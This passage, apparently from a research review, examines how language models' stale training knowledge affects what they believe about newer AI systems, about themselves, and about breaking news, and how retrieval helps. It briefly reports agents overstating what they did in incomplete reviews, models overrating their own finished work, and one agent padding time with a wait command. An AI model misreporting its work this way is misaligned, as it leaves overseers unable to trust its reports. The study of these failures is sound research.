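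The choice of models may also have affected the misleading rates. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate on four of the five tests, and Qwen 2.5 14B had the highest on the fifth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models have higher rates because they have learned more current answers. But GPT-4o mini also extracted the "current" answers from the web pages, and Qwen 2.5 14B helped direct the search, so their agreement with the reference answers may partly reflect their role in producing them. To reach its rate on Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini would have had to give the answer that was current a year after its release to nearly every question with an outdated key.

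Even if the true rates are lower, an outdated answer key distorts comparisons between old and new models. A newer model can appear less accurate because its up-to-date answers are marked wrong, while an older model gets credit for repeating the outdated ones. Phan and Nguyen guard against this by giving their answers a version date, 1 July 2025. By September 2026, further changes in Vietnam had made four of the 7,995 answers out of date, though they were still correct for 1 July 2025.

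### What ages fastest

Names and numbers in the news seem to go out of date fastest. In the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, perplexity rose most quickly on proper nouns and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Similarly, *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) sorted questions by how often their answers change and found that models did reasonably well on those with stable answers and worse the more a question depended on recent information.

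Technical details go out of date almost as fast, especially if they changed shortly before the cutoff. A model's answers often reflect that a library, a guideline or a map has changed without including the new arguments, doses or ward names. Accuracy hardly falls for functions that have stayed the same for years, or for most of what an encyclopedia contains about the past.

The amount of text about each change matters, as well as how quickly the subject changes. A new president gets worldwide coverage, while a new chair of a small organisation may get one press release. The low EvolveBench scores for organisations and athletes reflect this difference in coverage rather than ageing, but they suggest where models will be slowest to learn about a change. None of these studies compares all the subjects by a single method, so the order is approximate. They also have no separate results for AI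 products, although a company may replace its best model within weeks, before anyone has written much about it.

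## What models believe about newer AI systems

A language model often works with AI systems that are newer than its training text. Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge, for example, ends in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and even Fable 5.1 came out, so its pretraining text could contain little about its main competitors or the model it replaced. A model's "belief" about a newer system means only what its answers and choices imply.

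*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites trackers that put the life of a commercial AI model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Mark McDonald of Google DeepMind also gave 6 to 12 months for the release lag in a June 2026 talk, *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era* (Conffab). With a lag and lifespan that short, a model may be close to retirement by the time the first assistants trained on text about it are released. Most of the current models listed earlier have shorter lags, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

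Even after a new AI system appears in the training text, the text may contain much more about older systems, just as older answers often dominate on other subjects. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes this imbalance for programming tools, where coding agents keep choosing old tools with ten years of tutorials and forum answers over replacements with six months of announcements.

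New text can also describe old AI. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), the most cited estimates of which jobs AI could affect come from a paper led by OpenAI and reflect the language models of early 2023. In November 2026, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) still used GPT-4's version of these scores as its main measure of exposure to language models. A future model that learns from that paper will get a picture of AI that was already three years old when the paper appeared.

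### Ranking AI systems by name

Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked language models to estimate how well other AI systems do on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. They needed the estimates for a competition in which a program predicts whether a system will answer each question on an unfamiliar benchmark correctly. The program can see up to 31 of the system's graded answers, but it has to make its first predictions before seeing any.

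Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the share of a benchmark's questions that an AI system would answer correctly. For each estimate, the prompt gave the system's name, developer and release date, the software it ran in and its reasoning setting. The prompt also contained eight worked examples, each giving the measured accuracy of a system on a public benchmark, and up to eight sample questions.

On 400 cases from benchmarks that the researchers had not used in development, the estimates had a typical error of 13 percentage points, compared with 25 for always guessing 50%. The researchers also calculated how many graded answers would give an equally good estimate, using the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k correct answers out of n. Opus's estimates were as good as those from about eight graded answers on these cases and about four on the competition's own benchmarks, though the uncertainty range for the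 second figure is zero to ten.

GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon received the same prompt for 357 cases in which the system came out before all three models' knowledge cutoffs. These cases contained 4,181 pairs of systems tested on the same benchmark. The three models picked the more accurate system in 77–80% of the pairs, while always picking the newer system would have been right in 64%.

For Opus, nearly all of this knowledge came from the name. In a larger set of cases, it ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly from the name and sample questions alone, and 82.0% with the full description. When the researchers hid the name, developer and release date, its estimates were barely better than always guessing 50%. The researchers also fitted a regression, a simple formula that predicts accuracy from the developer, the release date and parts of the name, such as "mini", "pro" or a version number. The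 regression ordered only 74.4% of pairs correctly, so Opus had learned more about these systems than can be inferred from their names and dates.

Much of that advantage disappeared for systems released after a model's own cutoff. The table shows how many percentage points better or worse each model did than ordering the systems by release date.

| Estimating model | What counts equally | Systems before its cutoff | Systems after its cutoff |
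|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Each pair | +16 | −7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Each pair | +14 | +3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Each benchmark | +21 | −4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, neutral prompt | Each benchmark | +16 | +8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default prompt | Each benchmark | +14 | +10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, default prompt | Each benchmark | +10 | +7 |

GPT-4.1, whose cutoff is June 2024, lost most of its advantage over release-date order whether benchmarks or pairs are weighted equally. With benchmarks weighted equally, it went from 21 points ahead to 4 points behind. With pairs weighted equally, it was still 3 points ahead.

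The researchers tested Opus and GPT-6.2 Sol on a public table of scores kept by Epoch AI, which included 44 systems released after both models' cutoffs. On these systems, Opus kept an 8-point lead over ordering by release date. But the regression, which has no training text to go out of date, lost about as much accuracy on them as Opus did. Newer systems are therefore harder to order from their names and dates even without stale knowledge, so the drop can't be attributed to stale knowledge alone.

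Opus's remaining information about the newer systems may have been quite general. It beat the regression by only 3 points, which could be chance. It beat release-date order only in ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against everyone else's, and did no better than release date within either group. Opus may simply have applied earlier information about which companies build strong models. Published scores on other benchmarks, which Opus did not see, predicted the order of the newer systems best, with 83% of pairs correct.

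### Whether models expect too little of newer systems

An ordering test cannot show whether a model underestimates newer systems overall. Suppose three new systems score 60%, 70% and 90%, and a model expects 40%, 50% and 70%. Every estimate is 20 points too low, yet the model orders all three pairs correctly. The other main measure used by Shan and colleagues has the same limit. For each benchmark, they calculate

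share explained = 1 − variance of the errors / (reliability × variance of the true accuracies),

where reliability corrects for the luck involved in a limited number of questions. They subtract the average error first, so the example would get a perfect score of 100%. On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems, all older than its cutoff, Opus explained 50–89% of the differences between systems.

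A small pilot suggests that the overall level of a model's estimates can be far off. In 13 cases with systems released from June 2026 onwards, Opus's typical error was 30 points, hardly better than the 32 points for always guessing 50%. This figure doesn't show whether the estimates were too low or too high. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models could usefully predict which benchmarks would be harder, even after their cutoffs, but had trouble predicting the scores themselves.

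In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when particular scientific advances would happen. The advances dated from January 2024 to March 2026, and the main results cover those that came after each model's cutoff. All six models gave dates that were too late on average. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

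One question concerned OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer. The models were told that the best score in April 2026 was 79.6% and asked when a system would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. Because the models had the current score, their error came from underestimating how fast it would rise, not from relying on an old one.

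The main result is weaker evidence of pessimism than it looks, because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. It counts a four-year error if a model expected an advance in 2029 and it happened in 2025, but it leaves out any advance that a model expected to happen in 2025 and that still hasn't happened. Even an unbiased forecaster would therefore seem to predict advances too late. The age of a model's knowledge doesn't explain the errors well either, since Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o have cutoffs only two months apart.

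The models also dated advances in AI comparatively well. Wu and colleagues score each date as exp(−0.1 × error in months), so a perfect answer gets 1. The average was 0.48 for AI, equivalent to missing by about seven months every time, and 0.20 for chemistry, equivalent to 16 months. Models may do better on AI than on slower or less predictable sciences even when their knowledge of AI is badly out of date.

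People dated AI advances better than GPT-4o when given the same background documents, scoring 0.65 against 0.54. The participants skipped any advance they recognised, but their general sense of recent AI may still have helped them, because they had lived through the period and GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023. People can also expect too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% for the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, but the best score at the end of the year was 81%.

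*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found that five recent models underestimated how much a change to a machine-learning program would raise or lower its score. The models were given the program's code and current score, and the study did not compare training dates, so it provides little evidence about outdated views of AI.

It is therefore still unclear whether models underestimate existing newer systems. Researchers could test this by asking a model to estimate the accuracy of systems released after its cutoff and reporting the average signed error.

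### Rejected names and retired models

In June 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor posted a complaint titled *FALSE BUG* about BugBot, the editor's code-review tool. The user had switched a program from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4. BugBot warned that the new model name was invalid because "Claude 4" did not exist, and that requests using it would fail. The name was valid, and it contained a date, 14 May 2025, which might have suggested that the model was new. The user guessed that BugBot ran on an older model and had not received the current date.

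Following the warning would eventually have caused the predicted failure. According to the dates Kim collected, Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025 but kept Claude Sonnet 4 running until June 2026. *Model Discrepancy*, another post on the same forum, describes a model that rejected the name Claude Sonnet 4 even though its system prompt said that was its name.

Agents also choose old models when they write software. In the talk on Conffab, McDonald showed a program that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written to connect to Gemini. The code called Gemini 1.0, which Google had already shut down, so the program failed on its first run. A user of Replit, a service whose agent builds apps, complained in *Why is Replit by default implementing depreciated LLM versions* that the agent kept trying to connect to GPT-3.5, even though the user had looked up newer model names and supplied them.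 A reply, apparently from Replit's staff, said the agent's tools already contained a current list of model names, but the models sometimes did not follow it.

These reports don't show how often such mistakes happen. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) ran a related test with 117 requests for code that uses Gemini. Without extra documentation, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash passed 6.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. McDonald later reported 0% for the Gemini 2.5 models and over 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had a more recent cutoff and extra training on Google's current software kit. A model failed if its code used an old kit, so the test mainly measures outdated programming knowledge. It only indirectly measures whether a model would choose a retired version of Gemini.

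An outdated model name can cause failures long after someone writes it. Kim studied thousands of public code changes in which programmers replaced a retired model. In 94% of these programs, the model's name was written directly into the code, and an estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown. Some of the failures were easy to miss. After the shutdown, one program that identified breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Kim did not trace the old names to coding agents, and many were probably valid when somebody chose them. But when an agent starts a new project with a nearly retired model, the same kind of failure can happen sooner.

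### Effects on delegation, review and advice

An agent that coordinates other AI systems has to decide which tasks to delegate. If it expects a newer system to be as weak as those described in its training text, it might keep the hard tasks for itself or give them to a familiar older model. Its decision also depends on how it judges its own abilities, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models answer questions about themselves largely from a general idea of how AI behaves.

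*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents reviewing large collections of documents delegated parts of the work to subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs and GLM-5.3 in 74, while Claude Opus 5 never did. The study did not examine what the agents expected of their subagents, so the differences could reflect habits from post-training as easily as beliefs about AI.

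*DecisionBench* (2026) tests delegation between named models, but in most of its conditions the agent receives a description of ten other agents, including their strengths and weaknesses. The agent also receives instructions to delegate when another agent has a materially higher pass rate on the relevant skill. These descriptions and instructions replace the beliefs the agent would otherwise have relied on. An experiment could isolate the effect of those beliefs by keeping the helper the same and changing only the name the coordinating agent sees.

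Outdated beliefs might also affect how far an agent trusts another's work. A reviewer whose knowledge of AI dates from 2024 could reject a correct result because it seems too difficult for a machine, or look for mistakes that newer systems seldom make. In the case of BugBot's warning, a reviewer rejected correct code because it did not know about a newer model, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. Some distrust is justified. In the overclaiming study, Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable left 128 reviews incomplete and explicitly overstated what they had done in 87 of them.

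*Scalable Delphi* (2026) partly measures how well models judge what an attacker can do. In it, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often various AI agents succeed at Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. When the prompt included information about other agents, the models' errors averaged 4.5 and 4.9 percentage points, respectively. For agents whose results came out after the models' cutoffs, the errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points, but with only 11 and 8 such agents, the increases could be due to chance. When the models had to recall success rates without information about other agents, the errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points.

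A model can therefore judge a new attacker fairly well if it has recent results for comparable systems. A model that gives security advice from memory might plan for weaker attackers than now exist, but the size of these errors does not show whether models underestimated attackers. Success in exercises is also only a rough guide to what an attacker could do to a real organisation.

Governments and economists already use models to judge what AI can do. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025), eight models rated 2.7 million tasks from British civil-service job adverts, estimating the share of each task that "current AI systems" could perform. Based on these estimates, the work AI could do accounted for about £7.5 billion in salaries, or 36% of the salary bill.

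Ledingham and colleagues treat the ratings as describing AI in late 2025 and early 2026. But one of the eight models, Llama 4 Maverick, has a stated cutoff of August 2024, so its ratings must be based on earlier systems. If the other models' ratings were also based on older systems, the £7.5 billion figure could be too low. The researchers rescored 93,000 tasks with earlier versions of two of the models, but those versions differ in ability as well as training date. Such ratings can depend heavily on the choice of model. In a study the researchers cite, three leading models rated the same tasks using the same instructions, and the highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest.

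Training dates seem to matter less for broad opinions about AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%. Kauk found no clear link between a model's estimate and its release date, though newer models should have given higher estimates if learning about stronger systems raised them. Newer models differed only in that their estimates were closer together.

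This does not show that the newer models had an accurate picture of current AI. Kauk suggests that the answers mostly echo what people have written, including published surveys of experts. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned experts, surveys or similar sources. An official who asks a new model about AI risks may therefore get opinions that sound recent but that people formed about much older systems.

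## What models believe about their own abilities

A model's pretraining text is older than the model, so it can't describe what the model can do. When a user asks which model it is, how long a job will take or whether it can do the job at all, the model has to draw on other material, such as descriptions of older models and people's accounts of how long work takes them and what they find hard. Post-training can teach the model a name and a way of describing itself, but the developer can only measure the finished model's abilities after training ends.

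A web page from 2023 might state that language models are bad at long multiplication. A model from 2026 trained on this page could repeat the claim about itself and then multiply correctly. The model would be underestimating itself in the same way that models can underestimate newer AI systems.

### Naming the wrong model

The simplest mistakes concern a model's name. In July 2025, the user who started the forum thread *Model Discrepancy* asked Claude Sonnet 4 which model it was, and it correctly gave the name in its system prompt. The user then told it to ignore the system prompt and give its true name. It answered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning that, as far as it knew, Claude Sonnet 4 did not exist. It stuck to this answer when the user asked where the name Claude Sonnet 4 came from.

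The user concluded that the code editor, Cursor, was secretly running the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's visible reasoning suggests otherwise, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not have that feature. The model had also been told to ignore the prompt, the only source likely to contain the right name, so it had to guess from its training text.

Other users got wrong names without such an instruction. In *Claude replies it is 3.5 / 3.7 / 4*, a user who made Sonnet 4 begin every reply with its name reported that it called itself 3.5 in 40% of replies, 3.7 in 50% and the correct 4 in 10%. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, ihssmaheel reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, consistently called itself Claude Sonnet 4 in Google's coding tool Antigravity.

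Controlled tests suggest that most models can name the family they belong to but not their exact model. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine named the right family every time, but GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, called itself Claude in half its answers. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials and never gave their exact name. A wider survey, *Just Ask* (2026), found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, probably because their training data included a lot of text by or about OpenAI's assistants.

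Even a model's information about itself can be outdated. Bai and colleagues also asked the ten models which of them had written a given text. GPT-5 ruled out its own name on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet, which was true when people wrote its training text.

A model that mistakes itself for an older or smaller one might rate its own abilities lower, because models associate names with quality. In the same test, 97.7% of guesses about the longer texts named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of them. Some models took "mini" or "flash" in a name as a sign of weaker writing. None of these studies tested whether a wrong name changes how a model rates itself, and the exact name may matter little if models rely mostly on a general idea of AI, as *Strangers to Themselves* found.

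### Predicting how long a task will take

Researchers can check a model's time estimates exactly by timing it. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 tasks, from writing a greeting program to building a tool that searches text for patterns. Each model first estimated how many seconds it would need. On average, GPT-5's estimates were 7.0 times too long and GPT-4o's were 4.4 times too long. Two small open models underestimated the time on most tasks, with median estimates of 55% and 78% of the true time.

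These jobs were short, and most took the larger models well under a minute. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested newer models on 222 tasks, including programming, computer use and reproducing research, some of which can take hours. Each model worked as an agent in its developer's own software. It forecast its working time in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit. The last column of the table averages the ratio of forecast to actual time so that a forecast of twice the actual time and a forecast of half the actual time cancel out.

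| Model | Median forecast | Median working time | Forecasts that were too long | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3 |

Individual forecasts can be far off even when the average ratio is near 1. Fable 5.1's forecasts were typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.6, and Sol's by a factor of 3.8.

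Earlier tests used a different mix of tasks. In runs that scored at least 95%, Claude Fable 5's estimates were 3.1 times too long and Sol's were 9.9 times too long. Short exam questions made up a third of the earlier set and less than a quarter of the later one. Both models overestimated most on short tasks, which may partly explain why Sol's results differed between the two sets.

The three models in the table had the same median forecast, so Fable 5.1 and Astra may look better than Sol largely because they worked for longer. A preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows more clearly how a model can seem to get better at estimating time just by becoming slower. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict about an hour and a half for rebuilding a computer program, whichever program it was. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its guess looked accurate, while GPT-5.5 took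 17.5 minutes.

### Why the estimates are wrong

One possible explanation is that the models' expectations are out of date. Most of what people have written about how long work takes describes human work, and the rest describes older AI systems. Another is that a model has no access to a clock or to its own speed. Its working time is roughly

working time = tokens generated / tokens per second + time spent waiting for tools,

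and the weights cannot contain the middle term, because it depends on the hardware. In an example from Garikaparthi, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer. Some companies also sell the same model at different speeds.

A wording experiment shows that the models do not simply copy human durations. In 4,100 separate sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%, so noise from the phrasing does not fully explain the difference. For one large program, Fable 5 predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person.

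The models estimated that they would finish long tasks about ten times faster than a person, but short tasks no faster. They also overestimated the time for short tasks the most. Human durations may therefore still influence their estimates for short tasks, even though the models have learned that AI does long tasks faster.

Models also seem to judge how long a task will take by how hard it sounds. Garikaparthi asked four models which of two tasks would take longer. They were nearly always right on random pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other. On 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder was the quicker one, GPT-5 was right only twice, and the other three scored close to 50%. A model guessing at random would score as low as GPT-5 about 3% of the time, but the chance of at least one such score among four guessing models is about one in eight.

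Other results fit better with the explanation that models lack access to their own speed. When Garikaparthi switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B, one of the small open models, it produced three to five times as many tokens, but its estimates did not allow for the extra time. Its median estimate fell from 78% to 59% of the true time. GPT-5's median estimate was 7.8 times too long at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 times too long at the highest. The ratio fell mainly because GPT-5 took longer at the highest setting. Expectations based on human work would make estimates too long, so they cannot easily explain why the small models' estimates were usually too short.

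An agent that has not measured something itself may also rely on another agent's figure. In AI Village, a project in which several agents have worked together on computers since April 2025, agents that had just seen another agent's time estimate gave one within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. Once, an agent reported "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds and a third then repeated it, but their agreement was no evidence that it was right.

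Both explanations could be partly true, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that their experiments do not show where the estimates come from. To find out, they suggest telling a model its speed or running it on much faster hardware. A researcher could combine these tests by running the same weights at normal and double speed, stating the speed in the prompt, and asking for estimates in both tokens and minutes. If the main problem is that the model doesn't know its speed, the estimates in minutes should become accurate and, on tasks with little waiting, roughly halve at double speed. If the model relies mainly on old expectations, those estimates should barely change. If the token estimates are also wrong, the model has misjudged the amount of work, and neither explanation is enough.

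Some evidence already exists on how well models estimate the amount of work a task needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped five models at each step of a task and asked how many more tokens, or how much more money, time or storage space, they would need. The models underestimated more often than they overestimated in all 20 combinations of model and task type. A model that expects too few tokens but too many minutes must be assuming that it or its tools work more slowly than they do. But nobody in these studies asked for both estimates on the same task.

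### Predicting success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, whereas models that judged themselves mainly by what they had read about weaker predecessors should underestimate it. Most could still tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but there was no such trend for GPT or Llama.

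Another of their experiments attached a cost to failure. The models received a series of nine work contracts, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. If p is the probability of success, then

expected profit = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so a contract is worth accepting only if p is above one half. Suppose that the true probability is 40% and the model believes it is 70%. It expects to gain 40 cents and accepts, but on average it loses 20. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly sensible given their own estimates. They did badly because the estimates were too high.

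Models did not reliably become less overconfident as they worked through longer tasks. Ten models worked on 499 software repairs and re-estimated their probability of success after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, partly because their confidence also gradually rose on repairs that they would fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Lin and colleagues similarly found that models usually recognised failure only in the last fifth of a failed attempt.

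These models are older than the current ones, but the pattern does not suggest that overconfidence comes from old training text, because text about weaker systems should make a model underestimate its abilities. Post-training may reward confident answers, or the models may be poor at predicting their own mistakes, but none of these experiments isolates the cause.

### Rating finished work

Models can also misjudge work they have already done. In the preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents rebuilt programs and then estimated their scores out of 100 without seeing the official tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves 20 points too high on average. Sol sometimes gave itself a mid-90s score for work that scored below 50. Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than ten points. For example, it gave itself 86 on each of two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

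Opus 5 underrated its work partly because its scores were so high. Its average was 96.8, which left almost no room to overrate itself on most tasks, so any allowance for doubt made its estimate too low. When it did badly, it overrated itself too. Opus 5 and Sol both failed to rebuild the programming language PHP, with scores of 7 and 14.5, but each guessed about 70. The question may also have lowered Opus 5's estimates, because being asked "How well did you do?" after finishing may suggest that something went wrong. But Sol was asked the same question and still overrated itself, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

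Opus 5 can underrate a good program, but it also sometimes overstates its certainty about facts. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which it confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

The models tested usually overestimated how long they would take and how often they would succeed, and underestimated how many tokens they would need. They rated their own finished work sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A single correction, such as telling a model that it is more capable than it thinks, would therefore improve some of these estimates and make others worse.

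### What has helped

Agents can judge fairly accurately how long they have spent on a task if they have a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. With a tool that showed the elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Without it, they were still close, because the record of a session contains many timestamps and messages such as "Finished in 2.34s". After the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and those of Fable 5.1 and Astra rose to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from short exam questions. On the other tasks, Sol was wrong by a factor of only 1.7.

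Agents do not always work for the requested time, even when they can check a clock. In the main experiment, the researchers told agents to work for a set period and gave them a way to check the time. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable once thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to wait until the time was up.

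Feedback from past attempts has had mixed results. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off its time estimate for one task had been. Its estimates averaged 13.2 times too long on five tasks before the feedback and 2.3 times too long on five different tasks afterward. Part of the improvement may have come from the change of tasks.

In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, each model could see its earlier decisions and results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down about half the contracts by the fifth one, which was the right proportion, and its profits rose. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also improved. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. The successful models had mostly become more cautious, and had hardly improved at telling which tasks they could do. Even after nine contracts, every model predicted a success rate above the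 true 50%.

Lin and colleagues found that stopping an agent when it judged the task impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts and lowered the success rate by only 1.6–4.2 percentage points. They also trained a small Qwen model on examples of correct judgements, which raised its accuracy at predicting whether it could finish within the budget from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the amount still needed was harder, and even after further training by trial and error, the true figure fell within the model's predicted range only 47% of the time.

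Developers can also put facts about a model in its prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model's name and family and places it in a more capable tier than Claude Opus. This should prevent most mistakes about its name, at least in Anthropic's own apps, but it includes little about which jobs the model can do or how fast. The description can also go out of date. It calls Fable 5.1 the newest model in the Claude 5 family, which will be false once the next one comes out. A company that uses agents could instead record their success rates and working times for each kind of task, put those figures in the prompt, and update them whenever it changes the model or the hardware.

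## How search helps, and where it fails

Retrieval can give a model facts that its weights lack, and assistants rely on it to keep up with the news. To give the user a new fact, the model has to detect that the question needs current information, write a query, choose documents from the results, and answer from them even when they contradict what it learned in training. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

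### The gain in accuracy

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, measured how much retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or answering from fetched documents, helps with facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025. They collected dated facts from Wikipedia in ten areas, such as company leadership, and tested three models whose training text ended in 2023. One set of facts covers who held the title of world's richest person, which changed hands six times in the period. A simple question asks who held it on 20 August 2025. Harder ones ask for everyone who held it during 2024, or which company's share-price surge made Elon Musk lose the title on 10 September 2025 (Oracle's). The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

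| What the question needs | Memory alone | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent fact | 15% | 87% | 93% |
| Recent facts from several dates | 3% | 50% | 56% |
| Recent facts about several subjects | 5% | 25% | 46% |
| A fact from before 2024 | 61% | 10% | 7% |

Search helped a great deal with the simple questions, but GPT-4o still got about half of the harder ones wrong. The test was favourable to the model because the researchers had written the questions from the same collection of facts that it searched. But they accepted only exact matches, which may have lowered its score on answers with several names.

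Search also made GPT-4o much worse at questions about the years before 2024 than it was when answering from memory. The collection it searched held only facts from 2024 and 2025, so a search for the richest person of March 2014 could return only answers from the wrong decade.

Laws are harder to search than lists of office holders, because an old rule remains the right answer for the period in which it applied. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built a test called TIDE from 644 official documents on customs law in Bangladesh, issued between 1969 and 2025. Its 3,050 questions include ones about the duty rate on a given date and the order in which the government made a series of changes. GPT-5.2 averaged 35% from memory, 57% when it could search the documents, and 68% when the researchers put the right documents in its prompt. With search, Claude Sonnet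 4.5 averaged 58%, and none of the other seven models beat GPT-5.2.

For GPT-5.2, a perfect search would therefore have added about 11 points, and the model would still have got almost a third of the questions wrong. Some of those errors were about dates, since many questions required both the right rule and the right effective date for full marks.

### Deciding to search

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of WIRED, asked chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that the user's confusion came from sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it, saying that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Marcus adds in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that news organisations had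 already reported the capture when Barrett asked, and that Claude and Google did not make this mistake.

WIRED said the wrong answers were expected because the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an analysis for the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the old training data alone probably does not explain the first answer. The Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

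Marcus, a critic of language models, had got a correct answer within a couple of hours of the news and assumed OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. The retest cannot rule this out. OpenAI may have changed the rules for when ChatGPT searches, or the same rules may have produced a different decision on another try.

Chatbots do not search for every question because searching takes time and computing power. As CJR explains, an automated routing system decides from the wording and context of a question whether to use extra tools, and companies do not disclose how it works. A chatbot can therefore answer from its training data when it should have searched. Routing can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the news. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and therefore spent less computing power on it, which could lead to an answer from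 old data. The phrase "as of late 2025" in Perplexity's answer suggests that it drew on fairly recent documents, so it may have searched but used old pages.

CJR calls such failures a product defect, because the companies advertise search as a way to keep answers current. Users cannot see whether the system routed their question to search, and they have no reason to ask for a search when the answer is a flat denial. Even without a search, an answer with a warning that the model's knowledge was old would have done less harm.

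The incident does not show how often this happens. Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok a set of questions about the capture, and reported on 5 January that most of the chatbots answered accurately. But Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* recounts a later conversation, from 22 April 2026, in which ChatGPT denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, almost four months after he took office. It repeated the denial when the user corrected it. None of these reports covers the newest models.

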